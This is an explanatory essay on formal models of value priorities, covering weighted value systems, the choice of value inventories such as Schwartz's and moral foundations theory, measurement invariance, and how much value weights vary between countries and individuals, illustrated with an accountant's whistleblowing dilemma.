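# Modelling how value priorities differ between cultures and individuals

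## What a model of value priorities has to represent

People who agree that fairness, loyalty and liberty all matter can still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. A computational model of value priorities describes this disagreement formally. It represents how each available action affects each value, and how much weight a given person or group gives each value. Psychologists use these models to explain attitudes and choices, and computer scientists use them to build software that acts in line with the priorities of the people it serves.

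Suppose an accountant finds that a friend has padded expenses. The accountant can report it, warn the friend privately, or stay silent. Each option gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it serves each of three values.

| Option | Fairness | Loyalty | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Warn privately | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Reporting scores high on fairness and low on loyalty because it treats the friend like anyone else who cheats on expenses. A private warning scores 0.8 on liberty because it leaves the friend free to put things right. Four people in the accountant's position all accept these scores, but they differ in how much weight they give each value.

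| Person | Fairness | Loyalty | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Dan | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

To find what Ada would do, multiply each score by her weight for that value and add up the results:

- Report: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.625
- Warn privately: 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.595
- Stay silent: 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.36

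Ada reports her friend, though only by a margin of 0.03.

### The parts of the model

A *value* is a general goal or standard that people use to judge actions across many situations. The European Social Survey (2023), a cross-national survey of attitudes, lists fairness as an example. It separates values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions or objects. By that distinction, "don't inform on a friend" is a norm, and loyalty is a value that might underlie it.

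A *value ordering* ranks values from most to least important for one person or group, with ties allowed. Ben's ordering is loyalty, liberty, fairness. *Value weights* are numbers that add up to 1 and represent how much each value counts, so they carry more information than an ordering. Ada and Dan have the same ordering (fairness, loyalty, liberty), but Dan's weights are much closer together, and the same arithmetic ranks the private warning first for him. Choosing between options with an ordering also requires a rule for applying it, such as a lexical ordering, in which a lower value counts only when the options tie on every higher one.

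Because the weights add up to 1, a person can give more weight to loyalty only by giving less to something else. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic values is one of the main ones in psychology, likewise holds that the trade-off among competing values guides what people do. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, tested a problem very close to the accountant's. They asked 83 people online how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28), but neither the fairness ratings nor the loyalty ratings predicted willingness on their own.

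That last comparison is slightly uneven, because the combined score also drew on two forced-choice questions that the separate ratings left out. And a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people. Still, the relative priority did better than either value alone, and Waytz and colleagues also tested its effect experimentally. People assigned to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal were afterwards more willing to report than people who had argued the reverse (4.98 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale, and 4.67 against 4.30 in a repeat).

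The table of scores is the *grounding*: the account of how well each available option serves each value, before anyone's weights come in. A grounding together with value weights or a value ordering makes a *value system*, which yields a ranking of the options. In symbols, if $g_v(o)$ is the score of option $o$ on value $v$, and $w_{j,v}$ is the weight that person $j$ gives to that value, then the total for the option is

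$$U_j(o) = \sum_v w_{j,v}\, g_v(o).$$

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, use this weighted total because it is simple and easy to interpret. They define the scores from comparisons. For each value, the options are ranked by how well they serve it, and the scores are just numbers that reproduce that ranking. Some researchers use "value system" to mean only a person's ranking of the values.

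Ada's weight of 0.25 on loyalty has meaning only relative to the scales on which the values are scored, so *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against reading such a weight as a direct measure of how much someone cares about a value. If somebody scored loyalty from 0 to 10 and left the other two values on a scale from 0 to 1, Ada's unchanged weights would put silence first.

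Different weights can also produce the same ranking. A person with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 ranks the three options exactly as Ada does, so nobody could tell the two apart from how they handle this one case. A researcher who studies a person's choices can hope to find weights that give the right ranking, but these may not be the weights the person actually uses, if the person uses any.

### Two ways to disagree about loyalty

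Ada and Ben accept the same scores, so they agree about what loyalty requires of them but disagree about how much it matters. People can also give values the same weights but disagree about the scores.

Someone with exactly Ada's weights, who therefore cares about loyalty as much as she does, could still choose differently. If they think a quiet warning is one of the most loyal things a friend can do, they might score it 0.9 for loyalty where Ada scores it 0.7. That raises the warning's total from 0.595 to 0.645, which is higher than the total for reporting, so this person warns the friend and Ada doesn't.

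Suppose an analyst sees only the two choices and assumes that everybody shares Ada's scores. Only the weights can then explain the difference. With liberty held at 0.15, the second person's weight for loyalty must be above 0.28. The numerical error is small, but the analyst has misidentified the kind of disagreement. The inflated weight will also make predictions less accurate in cases where everyone agrees what loyalty requires. Anyone who relied on this analysis to change the person's mind would argue about the importance of fairness, when the disagreement is about whether a private word really helps the friend.

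This kind of disagreement is easy to find in real whistleblowing cases. In 2020 Sophie Zhang, whom Facebook had recently fired, leaked a memo alleging that the company had let politicians misuse its platform. She described herself as torn between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world. van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) build on her case in *Conflicting Loyalties*. Across three studies with 929 participants, they found that people who thought about a dilemma more abstractly were more likely to blow the whistle, particularly when they were thinking about loyalty rather than fairness. They suggest that abstract thinking makes people consider their loyalty to the wider group. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the rest, because it is correlational and comes only from the third study. Even so, if a model's loyalty column assumes that the accountant owes loyalty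 to the friend, the model will represent a person who reports out of loyalty to colleagues or the public as hardly valuing loyalty at all.

The situation can also change the scores. In the survey by Waytz and colleagues, average willingness to report fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 4.27 for a close relative. One natural reading is that the respondents kept the same priorities, but reporting a relative scores lower on loyalty than reporting a stranger. A model with no separate grounding would need a new set of weights for every culprit.

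In the extreme case, no change to the weights two people give their values would make them agree. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a table of evaluations and a separate list of weights, and illustrates this with four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. One friend scores the private car 7 out of 7 on power, tradition and safety, and car sharing 1 on all three. Another gives the opposite scores. Since the weights add up to 1, the first friend's total is always 7 for the private car and 1 for car sharing, and the second friend's totals are always the reverse. The two would therefore prefer different options even if their priorities were identical.

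*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) examines how far people differ in the situations and behaviours they associate with a value, mainly among students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In the first study, 630 participants described situations in which a value matters. About 62% of the Brazilians who answered for "protecting the environment" mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, against 3% of the Indians. In a second study, in Brazil and the United Kingdom only, participants matched behaviours to values. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of Britons chose freedom. But such large gaps were rare. Answers varied a great deal within each country, and for 86 of 137 behaviours both groups clearly picked the value the researchers intended. So people differ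 more in which examples of a value first come to mind than in which ones they recognise.

That partly supports the common modelling shortcut of fixing one grounding for everybody and letting only the weights vary. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people within a society nearly agree on what values mean. It argues that a shared grounding is also necessary for comparing two people's value systems. This argument has some merit, because if Ben and Cleo mean different things by loyalty, it is unclear what it means to say that Ben gives it four times as much weight as Cleo does.

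The shortcut works best when people agree on what a value means. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives traffic as an easy case, since nearly everyone relates security on the road to the chance of an accident. Guns are a harder case because security means gun control to some people and being able to defend themselves with a gun to others. Averaging the two readings could produce a notion of security that nobody holds. The paper suggests splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security", so that the dispute over meaning becomes one about priority, which weights can express. A modeller could likewise split loyalty into loyalty to a friend and loyalty to an employer, but each split adds a value to the list and another weight to estimate.

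### The three steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the task of finding these numbers, which it calls value inference, into three steps. *Identification* settles which values are relevant to the decision. *Estimation* works out each person's value system from what they choose and the reasons they give. *Aggregation* combines the individual value systems into a collective one. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several people's value systems or rankings of options into one collective result. If the accountant's firm wanted a policy on padded expenses that reflected its staff's values, it would have to decide whether liberty belongs on the list, then estimate weights for Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, then combine them.

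Keeping the steps apart matters because any of them can produce a bad result. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen called Amber who takes part in an online consultation on pandemic rules, and whose estimated value system looks quite unlike that of society as a whole. The list of values may have missed something she cares about, or the system may have misinterpreted her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from society at all, which casts doubt on the aggregation. Ben's result at the firm could be wrong for similar reasons. Perhaps the list has no entry for compassion, so loyalty received the weight that compassion should have had. Or perhaps he warned his friend because he feared a row with management, and the model attributed the warning to loyalty. More data on Ben's choices would not by itself add a missing value to the list.

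Researchers disagree about where the grounding belongs. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues put it in the second step, so that estimation covers how a person interprets the values as well as how they weight them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) say that the three steps leave it out, and treat learning what values mean in a given domain as a separate problem, value learning. Where it belongs matters less than whether someone does it. A team that goes straight from a list of values to a questionnaire about their importance has adopted a grounding without checking it.

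### What one ranking for everyone would assume

The alternative is a single universal ranking of values. According to *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, most of the literature on value alignment had considered only a single value system. As a description of people, a universal ranking is a strong claim, because it implies that Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan share the same priorities, and that whenever they choose differently, at least one of them has misjudged the facts, interpreted a value differently or made a mistake. Whether priorities vary by country, group or person is an empirical question.

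But a designer can adopt a single ranking as a policy without believing that it describes everyone's priorities, and simplicity is one decent reason to do so. Three weights that add up to 1 leave only two numbers to estimate. A separate set for each of the four accountants means estimating eight, and a separate set for every user of a large service means estimating a great many, each from little data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, allow a society's value system to contain anything from one set of weights, which is the most concise option, to one set per person, which is the most representative of individuals.

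Equal treatment is another. If an advice system followed each user's own weights, the friend with the padded expenses would face a formal report if Ada found out but only a private conversation if Ben did. That would look arbitrary to the friend. Ben could reply that a uniform rule built on Ada's weights treats him unequally by replacing his priorities with hers. It isn't obvious which complaint should take priority, but it probably depends on whether the decision mainly affects the person who makes it or somebody else.

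A single ranking is also more predictable. Its designer can publish it and test it before release, and users can know in advance what the system will recommend. Personal weights have to be estimated, and in close cases a small error is enough to change the recommendation. Moving slightly more than 0.03 of Ada's weight from fairness to loyalty changes her best option from reporting to warning, and few methods could measure one person's values that precisely.

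The policy is wrong for some people, but the model at least lets us count them. A system that applied Ada's weights to all four accountants would advise each of them to report the friend, even though Ben's, Cleo's and Dan's own weights put the private warning first.

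## Choosing the list of values

The accountant's case has three values because three are enough to show the arithmetic. A model of real people usually needs a longer list, and any value left off the list gets no weight. Psychologists have built several inventories that a modeller can adopt. Some cover everything people want from life, and others cover only moral concerns. The same word can mean quite different things in different inventories.

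### Rokeach's 36 values

Much of the later work derives from a survey that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. It has 18 "terminal" values, which are desirable end states such as freedom, and 18 "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving such as being honest. People rank the values within each list separately.

Rokeach had no theory for choosing which values to include. Schwartz (1994) recounts in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* that Rokeach collected candidates from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then kept a set that overlapped as little as possible. Rokeach hoped the survey would allow comparisons between any two countries, but he did not claim to have shown that the list was comprehensive or universal.

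Schwartz found no evidence in people's ratings for Rokeach's division of values into two lists. When 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both as nouns and as adjectives ("ambition" and "ambitious", for instance), the ratings were virtually the same. A modeller can therefore treat the 36 values as one list.

### Schwartz's ten values and the circle

Schwartz tried to supply the missing theory. He reasoned that every society must meet the biological needs of individuals, coordinate their dealings with one another, and keep its groups going. People express these requirements as goals, so a list derived from them should cover most of what any society cares about. He arrived at ten values, which *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided as shown in the last column of the table.

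| Value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition |
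| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |

The rows list the values in their order around a circle, so stimulation is next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one slice of the circle, with tradition on the outside.

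Schwartz proposed arranging values in a circle because earlier researchers had sorted values into types but treated the types as independent. He assumed that acting on one value has consequences for others. Someone who pursues personal success often neglects people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Accepting inherited customs gets in the way of seeking novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible, since both involve behaving in ways one's close group approves of.

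Putting compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other gives a circle with two axes. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

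The circular arrangement of values is useful for checking a model. An attitude that correlates with one value tends to correlate similarly with its neighbours and in the opposite direction with the values across the circle. If a model's estimates show loyalty to tradition and love of novelty rising together across a population, the modeller should probably recheck the data.

Schwartz tested the theory on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. They rated 56 specific values, such as "loyal" and "social justice", and for each sample he drew a map on which values with similar patterns of ratings lie close together. The two axes appeared in 96 and 94 of the 97 samples. All ten values formed distinct regions in only 29% of samples, although in 84% each one was either distinct or merged with a neighbour. Only ten samples matched the predicted order exactly, and the match was somewhat better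 in the West than in the Far East and South America. Since 83 of the samples consisted of teachers or university students, the evidence is mostly about educated people.

In this scheme, loyalty to friends is part of benevolence, equality and social justice are part of universalism, and freedom is part of self-direction. The three are neighbours on the circle. The circle shows which priorities tend to go together in general, but neighbouring values can still conflict in a particular case. People who care a lot about their friends may also care a lot about justice and, like the accountant, face a choice where they can't serve both. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* says that one act can promote neighbouring values but cannot promote opposite ones. This doesn't mean that an act which serves one neighbour must serve the other.

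### How finely to divide the circle

Schwartz had always described values as a continuum, like the colours of the spectrum, on which any boundaries are partly arbitrary. The 2012 revision divided the continuum more finely, into 19 values. These are the 17 refined values in the table plus two new ones, face (protecting one's public image) and humility (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things). Schwartz and colleagues tested the set on 6,059 people in ten countries and found that the 19 values could be told apart.

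Dividing a value more finely can show which part of it matters. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, but valuing one's own safety did not predict this view. A single security score would have hidden the difference. However, a model with 19 values has 18 numbers to estimate for each person, while the model for the accountants had two.

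Researchers can also merge the 19 values back into ten, or into four broad groups. Four would be too few for the accountant example, because fairness and loyalty would both become self-transcendence. If the merged score is the average of the two, reporting gets 0.5, the private warning 0.6 and silence 0.5. The warning also has the highest liberty score, so the model would predict that Ada warns her friend whatever her weights are, even if she would do something else.

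### Moral foundations and the dispute over fairness

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, covers only moral concerns, so it leaves out pleasure and personal success. Its original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. To count as a foundation, a concern should come up often when people judge others' conduct, provoke a quick emotional reaction and occur widely across cultures. There should also be evidence that people are born prepared for it, and a plausible account of how it evolved.

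The theory's founders never claimed that five was the final number. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues raise it to six by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists usually study.) *Equality* concerns equal treatment and outcomes, while *proportionality* concerns rewards that match merit or contribution. A person who wants everyone to earn the same and a person who wants the hardest worker to earn the most can both say that they care about fairness.

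Among 3,902 people in 19 nations, the correlation between equality and proportionality scores averaged only 0.21, lower than we would expect if they were one value. It ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so combining the two into a single fairness score loses more information in some countries than in others.

Liberty has a weaker position in the theory. The original questionnaire left it out, and libertarians objected that it ignored their core value. In response, *Understanding Libertarian Morality* tested 11 new questions on 3,732 people, 525 of them libertarians. The answers separated into two kinds of liberty, one about economic freedom and government and the other about living as one chooses, which correlated at only 0.27. The economic scale was reliable, scoring 0.81 for the consistency of answers across its questions, where 0.70 is the usual minimum.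 The three-question lifestyle scale scored only 0.60. These results make a reasonable case for adding liberty, but perhaps as two values. Atari and colleagues still list it as a candidate because no existing measure of it was, in their view, valid across cultures.

Morality as cooperation, a theory by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, treats moral rules as solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Its seven values are family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Atari and colleagues object that it leaves out purity, which matters more in less Western societies. It also does not list liberty separately.

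### Fairness, loyalty and liberty in each inventory

| Inventory | Fairness | Loyalty | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's 36 | Equality | No entry; nearest is true friendship | Freedom |
| Schwartz's ten | Universalism | Benevolence | Self-direction |
| Refined 19 | Universalism–concern | Benevolence–dependability | Self-direction–thought and –action |
| Original moral foundations | Fairness | Loyalty | No entry |
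| Revised moral foundations | Equality and proportionality | Loyalty | No entry; a candidate |
| Morality as cooperation | Fairness and reciprocity | Family and group | No entry |

Two lists can use the same name for different values. The revised moral foundations questionnaire measures loyalty with six statements, of which three are about one's country, two about one's community, one about sports teams and none about friends. Ben, who gives loyalty 0.60 because he sticks by his friends, could score well below a patriot who would report any friend. Schwartz explains "loyal" as "faithful to my friends, group", which is closer to the meaning of loyalty in the accountant's table.

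Fairness fits even less well. In the accountant's case, it means holding a friend to the same rules as everyone else. The six equality statements are mostly about equal incomes and resources, and the proportionality statements are mostly about pay and effort. The nearest match is "I feel good when I see cheaters get caught and punished", which is one of the two weakest indicators of proportionality in the set. A modeller who uses this questionnaire for the accountant's firm would measure opinions about pay more than willingness to treat friends impartially.

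### What direct comparisons found

*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* tested which of seven value inventories best predicted behaviour in the same 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. The main analysis left out four of the inventories, three because they were too unreliable and Rokeach's survey because its scores overlapped too much to separate their effects.

The refined Schwartz values did best of the three remaining measures. They explained 14% of the variation in helpful behaviour, 16% in mental health and 23% in environmentally friendly behaviour, after adjusting for the number of values in each inventory. A six-value inventory by the Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia explained 6%, 3% and 8%. A task in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger explained 2% of the variation in environmentally friendly behaviour and almost none in the other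 two.

This is decent evidence for the list of 19 values, but it has limits. The main analysis covered 236 students, 212 of them women, who reported their own behaviour. Valuing the protection of nature was, unsurprisingly, the best single predictor of environmental behaviour. In an earlier comparison that the article reviews, a simple measure of material against "postmaterial" priorities, such as free expression, was less reliable than Schwartz's ten values but predicted church attendance, life satisfaction and attitudes to immigration more consistently.

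Atari and colleagues compared their revised questionnaire with the original in three populations totalling 1,410 people. The revised version explained more of the variation in a range of outcomes, even without its proportionality questions. Neither comparison was between Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, so a modeller has to choose between them mainly by how well each list fits the decision.

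### Fixed lists and local lists

A modeller can instead draw the list from what the people concerned say or write. The accountant's firm could ask its staff what they would do about the padded expenses and why, then group the answers by reason and name each group. If several people wrote that the friend had children and debts, compassion would go on the list. Somebody still has to decide which reasons count as the same value, so it would be sensible for two analysts to group the answers separately and compare results.

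The main drawback of changing a fixed list is that results become harder to compare. Two firms that use the same list can compare their staff because both groups answer the same questions. When values are weighted, adding even one can change the weights of the others. Suppose a firm adds compassion, and Ben gives it 0.20 by taking a fifth from each of his other weights. His weight for loyalty falls from 0.60 to 0.48, although he cares about loyalty as much as before. Only the ratios between his original weights stay the same, so he still gives loyalty four times the weight of fairness.

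To check what his fixed list missed, Schwartz invited his collaborators to add values they thought were missing from their own cultures, and they did so in 19 samples. Nearly every addition fell in a region the theory already had. Chastity fell under tradition, for example, and "clever" under achievement. The one exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

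That result supports the ten values as broad categories, but a broad category can still obscure the value that matters in a particular decision. For example, a person may care a great deal about religious custom and very little about chastity. Because local researchers chose the additions, the test shows what experts thought was missing, and their respondents might have named different values.

A list that aims to be universal will also leave out values that matter only in some places. Schwartz considered spirituality as an eleventh value but rejected it because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples. That is a sound reason to omit it when comparing 44 countries, but not when choosing values for a hospice in one of the places where it did appear. Honour, another candidate for the moral foundations, came out of research on moral values in Iran.

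A compromise based on Schwartz's own procedure would be to keep a fixed core of values, add local ones, and record which core value each addition belongs under. At the accountant's firm, compassion would go under benevolence–caring and loyalty to the friend under benevolence–dependability. Both are benevolence on the list of ten, so the firm would need the finer list to distinguish them.

### Measurement invariance

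The same question can measure different things in different groups, and translation alone can change its meaning. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, examined a Dutch version of Rokeach's survey in which "family security" had become just "the family". Another item uses the word *eerlijk*, which can mean either "honest" or "fair", so a Dutch respondent might be rating fairness where an American was rating honesty. Because Rokeach's list also had gaps, they could use it to measure only eight of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out power and tradition.

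*Measurement invariance* is the requirement that a questionnaire measure the same thing in the same way in each group. Researchers usually test it with a simple model of how people answer:

$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is a person's answer to one question, $\eta$ is how much the person cares about the value, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The loading $\lambda_g$ is how strongly answers in group $g$ depend on $\eta$. The intercept $\tau_g$ is the predicted answer in that group when $\eta$ is zero. The test has three levels, each stricter than the one before.

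| Level | What must match across groups | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | Any comparison of scores on that value |
| Metric | The loadings | Comparing how strongly the value relates to other things, or comparing averages |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Comparing averages |

Suppose a questionnaire measures loyalty by asking whether people agree that everyone should defend their country if called upon. People in two countries care equally about loyalty, with an average $\eta$ of 3 and a loading of 1, but in the second country agreeing is good manners, which raises the intercept from 0 to 0.5. The average answers will be 3.0 and 3.5, so the second country will look more loyal. The second country's values can also appear in the wrong order. If its average $\eta$ for fairness is 3.2 and good manners don't affect the fairness answers,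 its people value fairness more than loyalty, but the questionnaire will show the reverse.

The original moral foundations questionnaire has a poor record on these tests. Atari and colleagues cite a study of its short form in 27 countries that found too little invariance for meaningful comparisons, and a comparison of Iran with the United States in which invariance failed at all three levels. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached the opposite conclusion from data on 30 societies, but it grouped them into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Atari and colleagues object to this division because it splits a continuum in two. Two blocs can also be similar on average while the countries within them differ, so the result only weakly supports comparing individual countries.

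The revised questionnaire does better, though on a more lenient test. Loadings and intercepts are very hard to match exactly across many countries, so Atari and colleagues used a method that accepts a scale if no more than 25% of its loadings or intercepts differ between groups. Almost all the loadings matched across the 19 nations. The share of intercepts that differed was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. By this rule, national averages for purity need caution and the rest are comparable. But loyalty passes by only 0.4 percentage points, and the 25% limit is a rule of thumb, so a small difference between two countries' loyalty scores shouldn't be given much weight.

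Schwartz checked whether each of his own values appeared in the same region of the map from sample to sample. "Loyal" fell under benevolence in 82% of samples, "freedom" under self-direction in 84%, and "equality" and "social justice" under universalism in 76% and 77%. Health was less consistent. In later data, it lay far from the other security values in 45% of 255 samples. These checks resemble a test at the configural level. They suggest that loyalty, freedom and equality mean roughly the same thing in most places, but they can't detect a shifted intercept, so they don't by themselves justify comparing national averages.

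If a scalar test fails, a modeller cannot claim that one country cares more about loyalty than another, but can still compare two people within the same country, provided the questions work the same way for both. The modeller can also fit a separate model for each country and, if the loadings match, compare how strongly loyalty predicts people's choices in each.

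## Deciding whether the ordering should vary by country, group or person

After choosing a list of values, a modeller must decide whether the model should have a separate ordering of them for each country, each group (such as an age group or political camp) or each person. Finer levels need more data, so they are worth using only if they improve predictions enough to justify collecting it. The average orderings of different countries are surprisingly alike, while people in the same country differ a great deal.

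### The ordering most countries share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rate Schwartz's ten values. Respondents scored specific values such as "loyal" from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The best samples, from 13 nations, were representative or nearly representative of the population. Schwartz and Bardi checked the results against samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and 19,000 college students from 54.

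In the 13 national samples, benevolence had the highest average rating, at 4.72. Self-direction and universalism tied at 4.42, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition, with power last at 2.35. Teachers and students ranked the values in nearly the same order. When Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ten ratings with the average of the other samples of its kind, 83% of samples had a correlation of at least 0.80. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 already showed the hierarchy typical of adults, though all six of their countries were in Europe, North America or Oceania.

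Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that the order reflects what societies need. Cooperation within families and other close groups comes first, then productive work, then some satisfaction of people's own desires. Benevolence supports cooperation, and pursuing power often damages it.

A high correlation across ten values can hide a disagreement about which comes first, so it is not enough to justify giving everyone the same ranking. Every black African sample put conformity at the top and rated self-direction unusually low, yet the priorities of Zimbabwe's teachers still correlated at 0.84 with the common order. Schwartz and Bardi think large households may explain these priorities, because they need firm rules to run smoothly. Some of the African data were unreliable, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the African samples agreed closely with one another (average correlations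 of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students), which random error would not produce.

The correlations also compare national averages, so they don't measure how much individuals agree. If every country consisted of equal numbers of Adas, Bens and Cleos, the averages would be identical, even though any two people of different types would disagree about which value matters most.

### Reading a country against the common baseline

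Nearly every group rates benevolence high and power low, so those ratings do little to distinguish one group from another. Schwartz and Bardi therefore advise comparing a group's ratings with the average for similar people elsewhere. They illustrate this with ratings from 149 teachers in Singapore and 1,688 students at five American universities.

| Value | Teachers, all nations | Teachers, Singapore | Students, all nations | Students, US |
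|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.68 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.45 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.41 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.25 | 4.71 | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.17 | 4.56 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.60 | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.41 | 2.91 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| Tradition | 3.02 | 3.58 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Stimulation | 2.92 | 2.78 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
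| Power | 2.38 | 2.47 | 2.39 | 2.67 |

A group can fit the common order of values well and still differ from similar groups in ways its own ranking doesn't show. Singapore's teachers and the American students both correlate at 0.89 with the common order. The teachers rank tradition only seventh, but they rate it 0.56 higher than teachers elsewhere do, the largest difference in their profile. The American students rank power last but rate it higher than students in general do. They also rate hedonism 0.70 higher and universalism 0.48 lower.

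A model can use the differences to describe what sets Singapore apart. To predict what a teacher there will choose, it should use the ratings, because they reflect the priorities the teacher trades off. If a modeller used the differences as weights, the model would put tradition first for people who rate it seventh.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

To compare countries with individuals, researchers divide the total variation in people's scores into a part between groups and a part within them. The share that lies between groups is the intraclass correlation:

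$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The share of variance in scores that lies between countries is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if countries differ but everyone within each country has the same score.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined this division in three data sets that used different measures of values. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values showed the pattern one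 would expect if culture were a system of meanings that its members share.

Fischer and Schwartz tested two other possible explanations of their results and ruled out both. The first is that people rate themselves by comparison with their compatriots. Someone in a very traditional country might then feel only moderately traditional, which would shrink the measured gap between countries. The second is that people in different countries have different habits in using rating scales.

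*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* grouped people by language instead of nationality. Among 144,857 workers in 31 major language groups, language accounted for 7 to 17% of the variance in values. The study used personality as a benchmark because culture arguably doesn't determine it. Language accounted for 3 to 12% of the variance in personality, which was not significantly different from the result for values. These percentages aren't direct estimates of the effect of nationality, because a language group can combine quite different countries, such as Spain and Mexico.

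A made-up example shows what a share of about 10% means. Suppose North and South are two countries of the same size. People in North give loyalty an average weight of 0.30, and people in South give it an average weight of 0.40. In both countries the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The joint average is 0.35, and each country's average is 0.05 away from it. The variance between the countries is 0.05² = 0.0025, the variance within them is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the ICC is 0.0025 / 0.025 = 10%.

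The averages clearly differ, but the two curves share about 74% of their area. A quarter of Northerners give loyalty more weight than the average Southerner does. If we pick one person at random from each country, the Northerner will give loyalty more weight about 32% of the time.

Knowing someone's country also helps very little in guessing that person's weight. If we guess 0.35 for everybody, our typical error is 0.158. If we guess 0.30 for Northerners and 0.40 for Southerners, the error falls by about 5%, to 0.150. With many countries, an ICC of 10% summarizes all of them, so some pairs will be further apart than North and South and others closer together.

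The share of variance that country explains depends on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, analysed answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to 243 questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Judges sorted the questions by topic. Country accounted for an average of 31% of the variance on sexuality and 26% on religion, but only 9% on science and technology. People gave family similar importance almost everywhere. A country label will therefore help more when modelling religious or sexual morality than when modelling the accountant's dilemma. Even on the topics with the largest gaps between countries, people differed more within countries than between them.

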